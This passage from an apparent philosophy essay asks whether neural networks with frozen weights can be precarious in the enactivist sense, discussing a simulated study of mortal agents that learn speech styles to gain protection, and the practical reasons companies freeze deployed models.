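where P counts the times that reply has won protection and N counts the times it has not. Encounters in which the request had a similar style count for more. With no experience the estimate is 0.5. After eight successes and two failures with very similar requests, it is 0.75. With a familiar partner, the agent also takes into account how that partner has behaved before. These counts are parameters that change in use, but they aren't network weights. The neural network that turns each request into numbers stays frozen throughout.

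Some agents grew up among partners who tended to protect them if they answered polite requests by pleading and businesslike requests by proposing an exchange. Others grew up with the reverse pattern. After up to 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite habits of speech and applied them to new requests from strangers. Agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners also lived about 1.4 encounters (5 per cent) longer than versions of themselves that ignored these differences.

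To isolate precariousness, Chen and Chen continued the lives of 200 adult agents under three sets of rules, then repeated this with another 200. They compared the reply that suited the partner with the other kind of reply. The suitable reply raised the chance of protection by about 0.30 under all three sets of rules, but its effect on health differed between them.

| Rule | Effect on health in that encounter | Effect on health at the start of the next |
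| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage accumulates until death | Better | Better |
| The program restores health after each encounter | Better | None |
| Health never changes | None | None |

The last column follows from the rules, since a difference in health can't survive a reset. The agents under the two milder rules also pursued an external score instead of a longer life, so the comparison changes their goal as well as the persistence of damage. It shows that an agent can learn to speak effectively with nothing at stake for its own survival, but it is weaker evidence about what having something at stake adds. Health only slightly affected what the mortal agents chose to say. Hiding it from the part of the program that chose replies changed the measured effect by about 0.05, on a scale where 1 would mean a complete change of behaviour.

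Chen and Chen also saved a snapshot of each adult agent and started every branch from it, so each agent that died "irreversibly" still existed in a file. By Froese's and Liu's standards, none of these agents was mortal. If precariousness doesn't require irrevocability, however, the saved copies don't disqualify the agents, and what matters is how each agent's processes depend on one another.

Damage to a bacterium is a failure of the machinery that keeps the cell going, whereas damage to the simulated agent only lowers its health value. The agent's planner, learned counts and rules of speech all work perfectly until the last encounter. The counts don't fade either, because the agent keeps a permanent record of every encounter, so an agent that never met another polite partner would keep its expectations about politeness for the rest of its life. Its learned tendencies are shaped by use, and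 using them can prolong its life, but they end only because a rule stops the program at zero health. These tendencies are closer to a habit than the translator's fixed skill is, but they still don't meet Di Paolo's definition.

Chen and Chen don't claim that it does. They describe self-production, organisational closure and norms that arise from a system's own organisation as a different and stronger target. One of their next steps is to give the agent a physical body in which some damage is irreversible.

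### What "cannot" applies to

The frozen-weights argument does not show that neural networks in general cannot be precarious. A network's weights can change while it runs, they can fade, and its own output could renew them. No published system described here clearly combines all three features with a measured dependence on exercise, but the argument gives no reason to think such a system is impossible.

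Frozen weights alone don't show that digital computation can't be precarious. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot ran on an ordinary computer, and its habits depended on exercise in the sense that premise 1 requires. To deny that the robot was precarious, an enactivist has to say that precariousness requires either physical decay in the system's own material or a loss that nobody can undo. Physical decay is a serious candidate, but it would make the weights largely irrelevant. Requiring a permanent loss is less plausible, since a digital chip might meet that condition, an analogue device can meet it without maintaining anything, and a bacterium could stop meeting it if someone switched on a nearby machine that could undo the loss.

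The frozen-weights argument still supports a claim about present practice. Companies freeze a model's weights partly for good reasons, since one set of weights can then serve millions of people and customers get the same model that staff tested. A network whose dispositions faded unless it exercised them would be harder to test and sell. These difficulties are reasons not to build such a network, and they may keep such networks rare, but they don't show that nobody could build one, as the claim that deployed networks cannot be precarious requires.
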